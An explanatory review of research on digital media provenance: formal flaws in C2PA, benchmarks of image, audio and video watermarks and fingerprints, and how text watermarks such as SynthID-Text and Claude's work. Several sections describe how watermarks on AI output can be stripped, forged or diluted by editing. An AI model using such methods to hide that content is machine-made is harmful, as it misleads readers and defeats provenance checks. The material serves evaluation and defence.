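*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz et al., April 2026) reports the first formal analysis of C2PA's core protocols. Most of the team works at UMBC, one member works at the NSA, and Krawetz runs the forensics company Hacker Factor. They examined version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators, and version 0.1 of the conformance programme, through which C2PA certifies products. For the formal analysis, they used the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer, which lists the distinct ways a protocol can run.

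The central property in such an analysis is agreement. If c is a claim and t is its trusted time-stamp, agreement means that

validator accepts c with time t ⇒ generator produced c with time t

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the UMBC Cyber Defense Lab's abstract for a February talk on the same work, reports that this holds for the assertions in the claim but not for the time. The generator's signature covers the claim, and the authority's timestamp covers the signature, but nothing the generator signs refers to the timestamp. Someone can therefore replace the timestamp, and the signature will still verify. In Golaszewski and colleagues' example, the validator displays the altered date with no warning that it may not be the original.

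If the time-stamping authority is honest, replacing a time stamp can make a file look newer than it is but never older than its signature, because the authority stamps only the current time and cannot stamp a signature that does not exist yet. C2PA describes a time stamp as evidence that the file and its manifest existed at a given moment, and that remains true of a later stamp. But if a tool presents that moment as the date of the picture, a photo of last year's flood can pass for one taken this morning. Golaszewski and colleagues propose that the generator put the time in an assertion that it signs, which would prevent this substitution.

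### Five goals

Golaszewski and colleagues counted only two security claims in C2PA. They added three goals they consider essential for any provenance system, and concluded that C2PA meets none of the five.

| Goal | Set by | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity: validators detect tampering with the manifest | C2PA | Validators accept signatures from revoked certificates |
| Weak file integrity: validators detect changes to the protected part of the file | C2PA | The same |
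| Time-stamp agreement: generator and validator agree on the time | Golaszewski and colleagues | A replaced stamp still verifies |
| Validator consistency: tools with the same version and trust lists agree | Golaszewski and colleagues | Tools give contradictory verdicts on one file |
| Strong file integrity: validators detect changes anywhere in the file | Golaszewski and colleagues | Some bytes can change without detection |

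An issuer revokes a certificate when it should no longer vouch for a key, for instance because someone stole the key. C2PA's security guidance treats content as valid only if the signing credential has not been revoked, but the specification lets validators skip this check. Golaszewski and colleagues cite a Nikon Z6 III camera, which Adam Horshack showed could sign an AI-made image. Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature as valid, while Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Neither tool showed that the certificate had been revoked.

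C2PA made checking for revoked certificates optional to protect privacy. The only method it permits requires the validator to ask the issuer about a specific certificate, which can reveal whose pictures someone is viewing. Golaszewski and colleagues prefer revocation lists, which the specification forbids. A validator downloads the whole list and searches it locally, so the issuer does not learn which certificate is being checked. C2PA also recommends that the signer attach the certificate's status at the time of signing. The validator then does not need to contact the issuer, but the attached status cannot reflect a key theft discovered later.

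The revocation problem probably also explains why the team's conclusion changed. In February, the team wrote in the talk's abstract that C2PA achieved its limited goal of making tampering with the assertions evident. In April, Golaszewski and colleagues reported that it achieved none of its goals. Both conclusions can be right. The formal models showed that the signature exposes tampering as long as keys stay secret and devices work correctly, but a validator that skips the revocation check will accept anything signed with a compromised key or by a compromised device. C2PA's threat model assumes attackers who do not start with signing keys but may try to get them, so the finding that all five goals fail applies after such an attempt succeeds.

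The strong integrity failure comes from an exclusion range, the specification's term for a set of bytes that the hash does not cover. Google's Pixel 10 Pro puts a photograph's location in an exclusion range so that the owner can remove it later without breaking the signature. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a Pixel photograph, and the validator Proofmode Verify displayed the false location without warning. C2PA never promised to protect those bytes, but a reader who sees a location beside a valid signature will reasonably assume that the signature covers it.

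Signed files can also stop verifying even if nobody has altered them. An image from a pilot programme of the Arizona Secretary of State validated in January 2025 but failed a year later, whereas US law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months. C2PA's remedy for certificate expiry is a trusted time-stamp, which keeps a manifest valid after its signing certificate expires, but someone has to add the stamp before then. An archive that uses this remedy relies on time-stamps that, according to the formal analysis, can be replaced.

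### C2PA's defence and its later changes

C2PA published a defence of its design in September 2025, seven months before the analysis by Golaszewski and colleagues. It responded to critics of its certificates by pointing out that web browsers and signed PDF documents have used the same type for decades. Golaszewski and colleagues also regard the underlying cryptography as well tested, but they object to how C2PA combined the components, and the certificates' good record in browsers does not address that objection.

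The two sides also describe the conformance programme differently. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*, from a group that promotes the standard, compares the programme to those that certify Bluetooth and Wi-Fi devices. C2PA writes that applicants must sign a legal agreement and provide evidence, and that a generator's certificate records a security level, which the issuer assigns after reviewing the product's architecture and its state at the time. Golaszewski and colleagues found that certification rests largely on companies' self-reports, with no examination of how the product works or of its source code. They also found no defined security requirements for validators. The accounts are more compatible than they seem, because the security levels C2PA describes apply to generators, but there is still little to support the promise that a certified validator gives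 the right answer.

A product can also receive C2PA's highest assurance level and still leave important information unprotected. According to the UMBC Cyber Defense Lab, C2PA lists the Pixel 10 at that level and the phone complies with the specification, but its first version left important camera metadata out of the signed claim. The assurance level measures how well the phone protects the signing process, not how much information the signature covers.

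Version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, adopted some of the team's suggestions. It now lets a generator declare which version it followed and lets software record which trust list it used to check earlier manifests (C2PA, 2026). Both help explain why two tools disagree, but declaring the version is optional. A validator needs to support only one version and may treat anything it does not recognise as absent, so tools built for different versions can reach different verdicts without breaking a rule. Trust lists are another source of confusion because C2PA planned to freeze its interim list on 1 January 2026 and move signers to the official one.

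Golaszewski and colleagues want the C2PA signature to protect the whole file, with additional signatures to record any later removal of private details. C2PA has instead let hashes leave out more of the file. Version 2.2 allowed one common type of hash to omit ordinary metadata, and version 2.3 added exclusion ranges to another type "to support more flexible hashing scenarios". Golaszewski and colleagues report that version 2.4, from April 2026, addresses none of their remaining concerns.

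The team advises against relying on C2PA yet for high-stakes uses such as financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. They would first require revocation checks, secure time-stamps, consistent validators, protection of the whole file and independent audits of certified products. Some caution about the team is fair, because Krawetz has published critical evaluations of C2PA since 2021 and the UMBC project began from the premise that the specification had vulnerabilities. But other researchers can check the main findings by running the same files through the same validators.

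The advice is strongest when a decision depends on a date, a place or a record that must last for years. A newsroom that keeps its keys safe and wants to show that a picture is the one it published needs much less from the standard. Even then, readers need a validator that can detect whether the newsroom's key has leaked.

### Combining manifests, watermarks and fingerprints

Young and colleagues are more hopeful about the same standard. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, and the study drew its experts from across Microsoft, so it is not an outside review. The study still describes weaknesses frankly. Its main table compares the three methods, alone and together, assuming state-of-the-art versions of each. The ratings are expert judgements rather than measurements.

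| Method | Resists forgery | Survives removal by platforms | Resists deliberate removal | Always available | Allows a high-confidence result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Watermark | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fingerprint | Yes | Not applicable | Not applicable | Yes | No |
| Manifest and watermark | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| All three | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

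No combination of signed manifests, watermarks and fingerprints resists deliberate removal. Using a watermark alongside a manifest helps when platforms strip metadata, and adding a fingerprint gives investigators something to search with when both the manifest and the watermark are gone. A high-confidence result requires a signed manifest. Laboratory tests are needed to measure how well watermarks survive in practice.

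Young and colleagues then listed what a checking tool could encounter. A manifest check has three possible results, and the watermark and fingerprint checks have five each, counting errors such as a missing registry entry. That would make 75 combinations, of which the study counts 60 as possible. Only 20 of the 60 justify high confidence, and these come down to two situations:

- the file has a manifest that passes every check, including the hash
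- the file has lost its manifest, but its watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file

In the second situation, the watermark restores full confidence only if someone removed the manifest but left the protected content unchanged, because the hash has to match. A compressed or resized copy gives a weaker result, which Young and colleagues would not show to most readers, or would at least clearly mark as weaker.

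The 60 combinations are not equally common, so the 20 that qualify do not necessarily cover a third of files. Young and colleagues expect most files to have no usable provenance until more companies adopt C2PA.

Even a high-confidence result shows only that the file and the signer's statements are unchanged. Young and colleagues also require a trustworthy signer and a secure environment before treating the statements as accurate, and they give the example of Microsoft generating and signing the file on its own servers. This requirement explains much of the difference between their analysis and that of Golaszewski and colleagues, who studied what happens when a signer's key or device can no longer be trusted.

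### Reversal attacks

A reversal attack makes authentic media look synthetic, or synthetic media look authentic. It can succeed even when every signature and watermark is technically correct, because it exploits how people interpret the result.

If someone uses an AI tool to change a trivial detail in a genuine news photograph, the tool signs an accurate manifest stating that AI modified part of the picture, and may add a watermark. A checking tool that reads only the watermark may then label the photograph as AI-generated or AI-modified. Readers can't tell from that label whether a corner was retouched or the whole scene was invented, and anyone who wants to discredit the photograph can cite it. Young and colleagues propose that the checking tool show where the edit was made, beside a small copy of the original picture, so that readers can judge whether the change matters.

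An attacker could use a stolen certificate to sign a manifest that falsely lists a camera as the source of an AI-made picture. Young and colleagues expect a good validator to detect this if someone has reported the theft and the trust list is up to date. However, Golaszewski and colleagues found that validators ignored the revocation system on which this defence relies. Until the theft is known, even a good validator may present the picture as authentic.

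A third case involves the date or place in a photograph's ordinary, unsigned metadata, which anyone can edit. Young and colleagues recommend that public tools leave this information out. This is harder than it sounds, because the Pixel photograph with the altered location had a valid manifest, and only the location field was unprotected.

Young and colleagues illustrated these cases with mock-up screens and left detailed user studies to later work. The cases show that a correct signal can mislead readers, but not how many it would mislead or how much the extra context would help them.

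### Devices that sign offline

A camera or laptop that signs files offline has a further weakness, because its owner may be the attacker. On most computers, the owner can replace or modify any program, including the one that writes manifests. Hardware can stop the owner from copying the signing key off the machine, but it does much less to stop an unauthorised program on the same machine from using the key. Such a program can produce a manifest that contains false statements and still passes every check.

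Young and colleagues conclude that conventional offline devices cannot support high-confidence results. They want manufacturers to put signing inside a secure enclave, a protected part of the hardware that even the owner cannot alter. Phones come closest, because Android and iOS can detect a modified device and confirm that the expected signing program is running. Ordinary computers are the hardest case, and most of their applications would need major changes. Cameras vary, and some professional models may include secure chips.

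The security level in the certificate is meant to let a validator distinguish a laptop's manifest from a secure server's. When Young and colleagues wrote, there was no guidance on how to display this level, and they expected each platform to choose its own approach. If both manifests produce the same badge, false statements in the laptop's will also reduce trust in the server's.

Young and colleagues ask C2PA to promote continuing, intensive red teaming of its specifications and the products that use them. They want the red teaming to cover attacks on readers' understanding as well as technical attacks, and any weaknesses found to be disclosed openly. C2PA acknowledges in its security guidance that the specification may contain mistakes that need an update.

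### When a manifest and a watermark disagree

Young and colleagues treat the manifest and the watermark as complementary, but each is checked without reference to the other. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) studied files in which the two disagree. The manifest mentions only human editing, while the watermark identifies the picture as AI-made, and both pass their own checks.

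C2PA's implementation guidance calls for a source type on newly created content. But according to Nemecek and colleagues, the specification does not require software that signs a picture made elsewhere to look for an existing watermark or to carry earlier information about the picture's origin into the new manifest.

They proposed a joint check that asks whether the file has a valid manifest, whether that manifest discloses AI generation, and whether a watermark is present. For the test, they sorted images into four combinations of signals:

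- no manifest and no watermark
- a watermark without a manifest
- a watermark and a manifest that discloses AI generation
- a watermark and a manifest that does not

The last of the four combinations is the contradiction. The test used seven versions of each of 500 AI-generated pictures, for a total of 3,500 images. Four versions covered the four combinations. The other three repeated the contradiction with pictures that were compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing. The joint check classified all 3,500 images correctly.

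The 100 per cent accuracy shows that one watermark decoder and one manifest reader worked under mild conditions that Nemecek and colleagues controlled, not how accurate the check would be in the field. The categories are defined by the same signals that the check reads, so the check has to be right whenever it reads them correctly. The decoder's task was easy because the threshold was 75 per cent of the hidden message's bits, and the decoder recovered about half from unmarked pictures, as expected by chance, and at least 90 per cent from every marked one.

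The number of images also overstates the evidence, because all 3,500 came from the same 500 pictures. For 500 independent pictures, the rule for tests without failures gives an upper limit of about 0.6 per cent on the error rate for similar pictures. The wide gap between the decoder's scores suggests its true error rate is even lower, at least for this watermark.

The more serious limitation is that the experiment included no camera photographs, and no files with a valid manifest but no watermark, as an honest news photograph would normally be. Nemecek and colleagues argue that the unmarked pictures show how the decoder treats such files, but those pictures were also AI-made. The researchers also processed the pictures before signing them. If a platform compresses a file after signing, it breaks the hash. The joint check would then find a watermark without a valid manifest and report no contradiction.

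The check also fails when the watermark is missing, either because an attacker removed it or because the AI model never added one. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey by Rijsbosch and colleagues that found adequate watermarking in only 38 per cent of AI image generators. Without a watermark, nothing contradicts a false manifest, and Nemecek and colleagues consider this more dangerous than a manifest and watermark that contradict each other.

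Some contradictions will have innocent causes. A photographer might use an AI tool for a small repair, then export the picture from an editor whose manifest records only ordinary editing. Someone could also forge a watermark on an authentic signed photograph, since Young and colleagues rate watermarks as open to forgery. Nemecek and colleagues call the contradictory state an "authenticated fake", but if a platform showed readers that label, attackers could exploit it for a new kind of reversal attack. The joint check is still useful for flagging files that a person should examine more closely.

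Nemecek and colleagues also submitted one picture to Content Credentials Verify, a public checking site. The site reported AI generation when the picture carried an honest manifest, but reported human editing and did not mention AI when it carried the misleading one. Both times it warned that it did not recognise the signer, because the manifests used a research certificate. In C2PA's terms, the manifests were valid but not trusted. The researchers expect the warning to disappear with a recognised certificate, though they did not test one. They also did not test social media platforms' moderation systems.

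### Who can be identified, and who can be watched

Better provenance records can put the people who make and view media at risk. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* reports that some of the standard's users want creators' identities always attached to their work, to protect their rights, but not every creator wants to be identified. The specification allows people to remove some sensitive details and calls for creators to opt in. The World Privacy Forum warns that companies may build products that override those protections, so reviewing the specification alone cannot establish that its users are safe.

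C2PA has reduced the role of identity in the core standard. Since version 2.0, from January 2024, the signer has been hardware or software rather than a person. A manifest can still include an optional statement of identity, which may be anonymous or use a pseudonym, but C2PA leaves the form and security of that statement to other specifications. According to its security guidance, C2PA does not guarantee the confidentiality of personal information.

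A manifest can also put readers at risk by referring to material on a remote server, because software that fetches the material reveals the reader's IP address to whoever runs the server. C2PA's guidance warns that this could endanger a reader's life in a country that prosecutes people for viewing certain content, and that someone could use remote references to make an innocent person appear to have viewed banned material. The specification does not require validators to fetch remote material. A privacy test should therefore record both the validator's network requests and the verdict it displays.

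People who film abuses may have good reasons to omit provenance, or may lack a device that can add it. Young and colleagues cite the human rights organisation WITNESS on the risk of a divide between content with provenance and content without it. As manifests become common, audiences may distrust footage that lacks one, including genuine footage of atrocities. The recommendation to show the public only high-confidence results could make this worse, because a phone video sent through several messaging apps would rarely qualify. Young and colleagues suggest that tools may then need to display clearly that they cannot establish a file's provenance, and that investigators should turn to other evidence.

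## Laboratory tests of watermarks and fingerprints

Laboratory tests can check Young and colleagues' judgement that watermarks survive platforms that strip metadata. Testers add watermarks to files or register the files' fingerprints, alter copies in known ways, and count how often the software still finds the mark or the right match. Because they know which files they marked or registered, they can also count false alarms, which is much harder with files found online.

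Watermark developers have usually run laboratory tests themselves, on their own images and against competing methods they chose. In October 2026, Kazempourradi and colleagues published a benchmark that tested watermarks and fingerprints for images, audio and video under one protocol. The researchers work for Original Pictures Technologies, which develops provenance software. The company developed none of the methods tested, and the researchers declare no commercial ties to the people who did, but the company still has an interest in which methods look ready for commercial use. The team has published its scripts and the results for every query, so others can check the numbers.

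### How the October 2026 benchmark worked

The team selected 12 watermarking and 35 fingerprinting methods, all openly available, and recorded the licence of each. They ran some watermarks at several strengths, which made 25 configurations for images, seven for audio and seven for video. The results do not cover proprietary systems such as SynthID.

The team then pinned the media so that every method receives exactly the same bytes. A list records a hash of every file, and fixed seeds generate all the random choices. The watermark tests used 85 images, 46 audio clips and six short video clips. When the team repeated its audio fingerprint tests, it got different results because the background music for two of the alterations had come from whatever spare downloads were on the machine, so that music needed pinning too.

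The marked files then went through 32 kinds of routine processing, 14 for images, ten for audio and eight for video. Those for images included compression, shrinking, cropping, blurring and changes in brightness. Each medium had one common setting as a minimum requirement, such as JPEG compression at quality 75 for images. To qualify for the ranking, a configuration had to keep at least 95 per cent of the watermark's bits at this setting, both overall and on its worst group of files. The worst group was included because an average can hide a method's failure on one type of picture. At one low strength, the image watermark PixelSeal kept 96.5 per cent of its bits overall but only 93.6 per cent on the smallest photographs.

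Before measuring robustness, the team also fixed the rule for deciding whether a file carries a mark. A watermark's payload is the string of bits that it carries. A "blind" detector has no particular payload to look for, and reports a mark whenever its own internal test succeeds. An expected-payload test compares the decoded bits with the payload on record for that file, and reports a mark if at least k of the n bits agree. If unmarked files decode to bits that behave like fair coin tosses, the chance of a false match is

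P = [C(n, k) + C(n, k + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2^n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of n. The team used the smallest k that keeps P at or below one in a million. For a payload of 100 bits, k is 74. For a payload of 16 bits no such k exists, because even a perfect match happens by chance once in 65,536 tries.

The team treated each original file as one trial, because its altered copies are not independent. They decoded each of the 85 unmarked images in four versions. If no version sets off an alarm, 85 trials give an upper limit of 4.2 per cent on the false alarm rate, using a two-sided 95 per cent interval. Treating the 340 decodings as independent would lower that limit to 1.1 per cent.

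### False alarms and surviving marks

The blind detectors in all four versions of TrustMark, an open image watermark, reported marks in images that had none. Depending on the version, 2.1 to 4.4 per cent of single decodings of unmarked images produced a false alarm, and 5.9 to 15.3 per cent of the images produced at least one in four decodings. These false alarms come from TrustMark's error correction, which repairs a damaged payload by finding a valid one close to it. A random string of bits is sometimes close enough to a valid payload for the repair to succeed.

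When the team compared the same decodings with the expected payload, none of the 85 images produced a false match. A service that uses TrustMark can therefore avoid most of the problem by checking each decoded payload against its registry. But the one-in-a-million false match rate was calculated with the coin-toss formula, and 85 images are far too few to confirm it.

Error correction also helps recover the exact payload. After JPEG compression, TrustMark, which uses error correction, recovered the exact payload from every image at its default strength. PixelSeal, the top-ranked image watermark, kept 98.8 per cent of its bits at its best-scoring strength but recovered all 256 in only 31.8 per cent of images. It still passed the expected-payload test on every image, which is enough to confirm a suspected source, but a tool looking up an unknown image needs the exact identifier.

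Every qualifying image watermark survived compression, shrinking, blurring and changes in brightness, but they differed in how well they survived cropping. When the team kept only the central quarter of the picture, TrustMark and Video Seal decoded no better than chance, while PixelSeal kept 82.6 per cent of its bits and the Watermark Anything Model kept 96.4 per cent. Making a mark stronger did not always help. After ordinary video compression, Video Seal kept 95.4 per cent of its bits at its highest strength and almost all of them at a lower one, though the test used only six clips.

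### Fingerprints at one false match in ten million

To test image fingerprints, the team built a registry of 98,985 product photographs from online shop listings. They altered each of 2,000 registered pictures in 35 ways, some much harsher than those in the watermark tests, such as pasting the picture onto another photograph. They did the same to about 1,500 unregistered pictures, using half of these to set the matching threshold for each method and the other half to check it.

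The main threshold allowed one false match in ten million comparisons, or about one per hundred searches with an unregistered picture in a registry of this size. At that threshold, the best fingerprint identified 75.5 per cent of the altered copies. It had won a 2021 copy-detection contest, ISC21, but its training data came with a non-commercial licence. The best method with a fully permissive licence, based on the general-purpose image model DINOv2, identified 65.0 per cent. PDQ, a hash that companies already use to share lists of known images, identified 49.5 per cent.

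These averages depend on the mix of alterations. Nearly all the methods worked well on compressed and resized pictures. After a crop that kept 70 per cent of each side, PDQ never ranked the right picture first, while a smaller DINOv2 fingerprint ranked it first 91 per cent of the time. When pictures were placed inside a screenshot, even the best method found only 18 per cent of them.

The figures depend even more on how testers treat near-copies. Shop catalogues reuse the same design on different products, and the team removed thousands of such pictures before scoring. When these pictures were left in, the contest winner's detection rate fell from 75.5 to 21.2 per cent, because the threshold had to be strict enough to reject near-copies that counted as different pictures. The removal rule also needs scrutiny, because it relied on three of the fingerprints under test and removed a picture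 if any one of them flagged it as a duplicate. When the team required two of the three to agree, the contest winner's rate was 66.5 per cent. Published detection rates are therefore hard to interpret unless testers also describe the near-copies in the registry.

A larger registry would need a stricter threshold than this benchmark could test. With ten million pictures, keeping false matches to one search in a hundred requires a false match rate of about one in a billion comparisons. A second check, which compared local details in the two pictures, did not improve detection at the same false match rate. The remaining false matches were largely near-copies, and their local details also matched.

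### Using a watermark and a fingerprint together

A service that uses both kinds of soft binding can fall back on one when the other fails. To measure the benefit, Kazempourradi and colleagues watermarked registered files, altered the marked copies and tried both methods on each.

| Medium | Watermark and fingerprint | Watermark succeeded | Fingerprint succeeded | At least one succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
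| Images | TrustMark and DINOv2 | 62% | 61% | 69% |
| Images | TrustMark and the ISC21 winner | 62% | 76% | 78% |
| Audio | AudioSeal and Chromaprint | 24% | 67% | 71% |
| Video | Video Seal and the ISCC Video-Code | 92% | 62% | 92% |

At least one of the TrustMark watermark and the DINOv2 fingerprint succeeded on 69 per cent of the image copies. If they had failed independently, the figure would have been about 85 per cent, but they often failed on the same copies, including large crops, strong rotations and screenshots. Each still succeeded on some copies where the other failed, with the watermark doing better on noise and added text and the fingerprint on padding and slight rotation.

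The rows for different media are not directly comparable. For images and audio, the software had to recover the exact identifier from the watermark. For video, it only had to confirm an identifier it already expected, which is easier. The last column counts successes without subtracting wrong answers, so it does not give the accuracy of a working service.

Adding a watermark can change an image's fingerprint so that it no longer matches the original's. This happened to 62.0 per cent of images with the ISCC Image-Code, which is part of the only open fingerprint standard on C2PA's list that covers several media, but to only 0.3 per cent with PDQ. The probable cause of the ISCC mismatches is a step that trims plain borders, because a faint watermark in a white background changes what the software trims. A service can avoid this problem by computing the fingerprint from the watermarked file that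 it publishes. When the registry held fingerprints of the unmarked originals instead, the ISCC code's detection rate on altered copies fell from 47 to 19 per cent.

### Deliberate attackers

The watermark tests in this benchmark covered only routine processing, but the fingerprint tests also included attackers. An attacker who knew how a fingerprint worked could hide every registered test picture from all the fingerprints based on neural networks, using changes too small for a viewer to notice.

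Attackers could also make an unrelated picture match a registered one, which would let them use the registered picture's credentials. This worked in 87 per cent of attempts against the contest winner, the fingerprint that had best survived ordinary alterations, with small changes to the picture and a slightly looser threshold. Against PDQ, only 6 per cent of attempts succeeded, even with larger changes.

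In 2023, Zhang and colleagues proved that strong watermarking is impossible in general. A watermark is strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it while preserving the quality of the output. As Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri explain in *Watermarking* (2026), the proof assumes an attacker with one tool that judges whether an output is still good and another that makes changes with a reasonable chance of keeping it good.

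The idea behind the proof is that a detector with few false positives must treat most good outputs as unmarked. If it flagged a large share of the acceptable essays on a topic, it would also flag essays that never had a mark. An attacker who can move from one good output to another will therefore eventually reach one that the detector does not flag, provided the changes can reach enough of the good outputs in a reasonable time.

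The result rules out a guarantee against every such attacker, but Delbianco and colleagues stress that it does not make existing watermarks useless. It also does not show how much an attack on a particular product would cost. Many people who repost a picture are not trying to remove its watermark, and in those cases the relevant measure is whether the mark survives routine processing.

Attack studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the limit matters in practice. *Beyond Generation* (2026), a paper on detecting fake faces, cites Liu and colleagues, who found that attackers could remove invisible watermarks without lowering image quality. It also cites Han and colleagues, who found that even basic alterations weaken SynthID's signal. Detection rates can still be high after such alterations, because a decoder can find a weakened mark if its score stays above the threshold.

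Omidi, Dong and Wang prove in *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack* that one scoring rule for Google's text watermark has a weakness, and report an attack that completely broke it. A claim about image watermarks is less settled. Weatherbed reported for The Verge in 2026, in *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*, that a software developer claimed to be able to strip SynthID marks from images and insert them into others. Google denied it, and Weatherbed's verdict was "Kind of, but not really."

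### Google's tests of SynthID

Gowal and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested their image watermark on 10,000 photographs with 30 alterations in six groups: colour, noise, overlays, image quality, geometry and combinations of these. The decoder detected 99.98 per cent of the marks when alterations were applied at random strengths and 99.72 per cent at maximum strength. For combinations at maximum strength, it detected 98.06 per cent. The best rival detected 90.62 per cent at random strengths and 83.37 per cent at the maximum. The maximum, which Google calls "worst", is the harshest ordinary editing in its chosen range, so it does not measure resistance to attackers.

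The team also had people look for visible flaws in marked and unmarked images. SynthID added the fewest flaws. StegaStamp, an older method, ranked first in several of the robustness groups but damaged the images most.

Google's researchers chose the alterations and their ranges, which could favour their own system. The October 2026 benchmark provides a partial check because it includes several of the same open watermarks. In Google's test, TrustMark survived changes in image quality but was found in only about 41 per cent of pictures after changes in geometry, while the Watermark Anything Model was found in 84 per cent. Kazempourradi and colleagues saw the same pattern with cropping. This agreement suggests that Google tested rival watermarks fairly, but it does not confirm the figures for SynthID, which the outside benchmark could not test.

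The figures are for SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, and may not hold for the version in Google's own services. The false positive rate of 0.1 per cent was an average over all the alterations at maximum strength, so some alterations may have produced more false alarms than others. At the average rate, a platform that checked a billion unmarked images would wrongly flag a million of them.

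Outsiders usually have to test SynthID through a public tool, and cannot easily separate faults in the tool from faults in the watermark. Fact-checkers at Lead Stories (2026) found that Gemini, Google's chatbot, repeated its result for the first file in a conversation when they asked about later files. The watermark may have been intact in every file. Google told them in July 2026 that it had fixed the problem in Gemini.

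Outside tests also tend to be small. The Intercept (2026) uploaded three pictures to Gemini: one that the White House had posted, a cropped and re-encoded copy of it, and another version of the photograph that an official had posted earlier. A test this small can reveal inconsistent answers but cannot provide an estimate of the detection rate. Testers who did not make a picture themselves may not know whether it originally had a mark.

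### How text watermarks work

A model can embed a watermark only where it has a choice of output. It has less freedom in choosing words than pixels, so text leaves less room for a watermark than images do, as Susser, Thickstun and Vidan explain in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026). Computer code leaves even less room than a story does.

A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, replaces the ordinary random numbers with numbers computed from a secret key and the preceding few tokens. Someone with the key can recompute these numbers and check whether the text fits them better than expected by chance.

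In the simplest version, the key assigns each possible token a value of 0 or 1. The system draws two candidates according to the model's probabilities and keeps the one with the higher value. If p(v) is the probability of token v, then

- C = the sum of p(v)² over all tokens, which is the chance that both draws give the same token
- chance that the chosen token has the value 1 = 1/2 + (1 − C)/4

In unmarked text the chance is 50 per cent. If two tokens are equally likely, C is 1/2 and the chance rises to 62.5 per cent. If only one token is possible, C is 1 and there is no signal. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". Real systems use several rounds of selection, but they have the same limitation.

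Editing a small share of the tokens can remove much of the signal. If each value depends on a token and the four before it, changing one token can spoil five values. When an editor without the key replaces a random share δ of the tokens, the average signal falls to (1 − δ)^5 of its original strength, so replacing 10 per cent of the tokens leaves 59 per cent of the signal. Because the detector cannot identify which values survived, it has to average them all and then needs nearly three times as much text for the same confidence. Delbianco and colleagues calculate that a provider who overlooked this would claim about twice the real tolerance for edits.

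Delbianco and colleagues also simulated a simple detector that can report a watermark as supported, not supported or inconclusive. When 10 per cent of the tokens were replaced, it reported the watermark as supported in 23.9 per cent of watermarked texts of 200 tokens and 89.9 per cent of those of 3,200 tokens. The result was inconclusive for about two thirds of the 200-token texts. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks signatories to watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, so a provider can follow the code and still produce many texts whose watermarks a detector cannot confirm.

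Calibrating the detector on the wrong kind of text reduced its accuracy more. When the researchers set its thresholds on unedited text and then tested text with 15 per cent of the tokens replaced, it wrongly reported "not supported" for 80 to 99.8 per cent of marked texts. The rate was about 10 per cent when the detector was calibrated on text with the same level of editing. The simulated text was much simpler than real language, and the edits did not include paraphrasing or translation, so these figures illustrate how miscalibration causes errors but do not measure the performance of Gemini or Claude.

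### What Google and Anthropic report about text

To test whether SynthID-Text affects quality, Google compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across about 20 million Gemini responses and found no statistically significant difference between watermarked and unwatermarked ones. This is good evidence that users do not mind the watermark, but the test did not measure how often a detector finds it. Google also reported that the watermark is easier to detect in longer and less predictable text, and harder to detect after editing or paraphrasing.

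Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic reports that its internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability. The company expects the watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite, and warns that short or factual passages may carry too little signal to detect. Unlike OpenAI's account of its own text watermark, Anthropic's explanation gives no false positive or detection rates.

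A positive result shows only that Claude probably helped produce the text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press offices could leave an AI signature on human writing by using Claude to clean it up or translate it. Anthropic's account supports this for translations, where Claude chooses every word. A handful of proofreading corrections, however, may leave too little signal to detect.

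According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, some settings available to developers can make Claude's mark unreliable on six older models. A test report should therefore name the model and its settings as well as the length and type of text.

### What outsiders can check without the key

Outsiders can repeat the quality tests, but a good result does not show that the watermark works. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) describes the strictest standard, cryptographic undetectability, under which no efficient observer without the key can tell marked from unmarked output. A model that met this standard would pass every quality benchmark, but outsiders could not confirm that the mark was there.

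The version of SynthID-Text in Gemini has a weaker property called distortion-freeness. Averaged over all possible keys, any single output is as likely as it would be without a watermark. This does not rule out patterns across many outputs that share a key, and neither property makes the watermark resistant to editing.

Researchers can run published algorithms with their own keys. *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (2026) proposes a way for third parties to detect text watermarks and tests it on SynthID-Text, using a key the researchers set, and on other schemes. Such experiments can reveal weaknesses in a design, but they cannot establish the error rates of Google's or Anthropic's own detectors, which depend on each company's settings and thresholds.

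Measuring those rates requires access to the detectors. Anthropic offers its text detector in a private preview to eligible organisations, including regulators, the media, fact-checkers and independent researchers. If such a group checked 299 human-written texts by different authors and got no false alarms, it could rule out a false positive rate above 1 per cent for similar texts. To measure the detection rate, it would need to generate its own texts in several lengths and languages and record how much each had been edited.

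Susser and colleagues argue that watermarks are better suited to measuring how much AI-made text a platform carries than to judging single documents. They compare this to testing wastewater for a disease instead of testing each person. A detector that misses many texts can still be useful here if testers know its error rates:

share of marked text = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

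OpenAI's figures for Romanian were a true positive rate of 42.2 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent. If a detector with these rates flagged 5 per cent of the posts on a platform, the estimated share of watermarked posts would be 9.7 per cent. But if users' edits had halved the true positive rate, the correct share would be about 20 per cent. The estimate also leaves out text from models that add no watermark or use a different key.

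## Tests of labels and verification tools on live platforms

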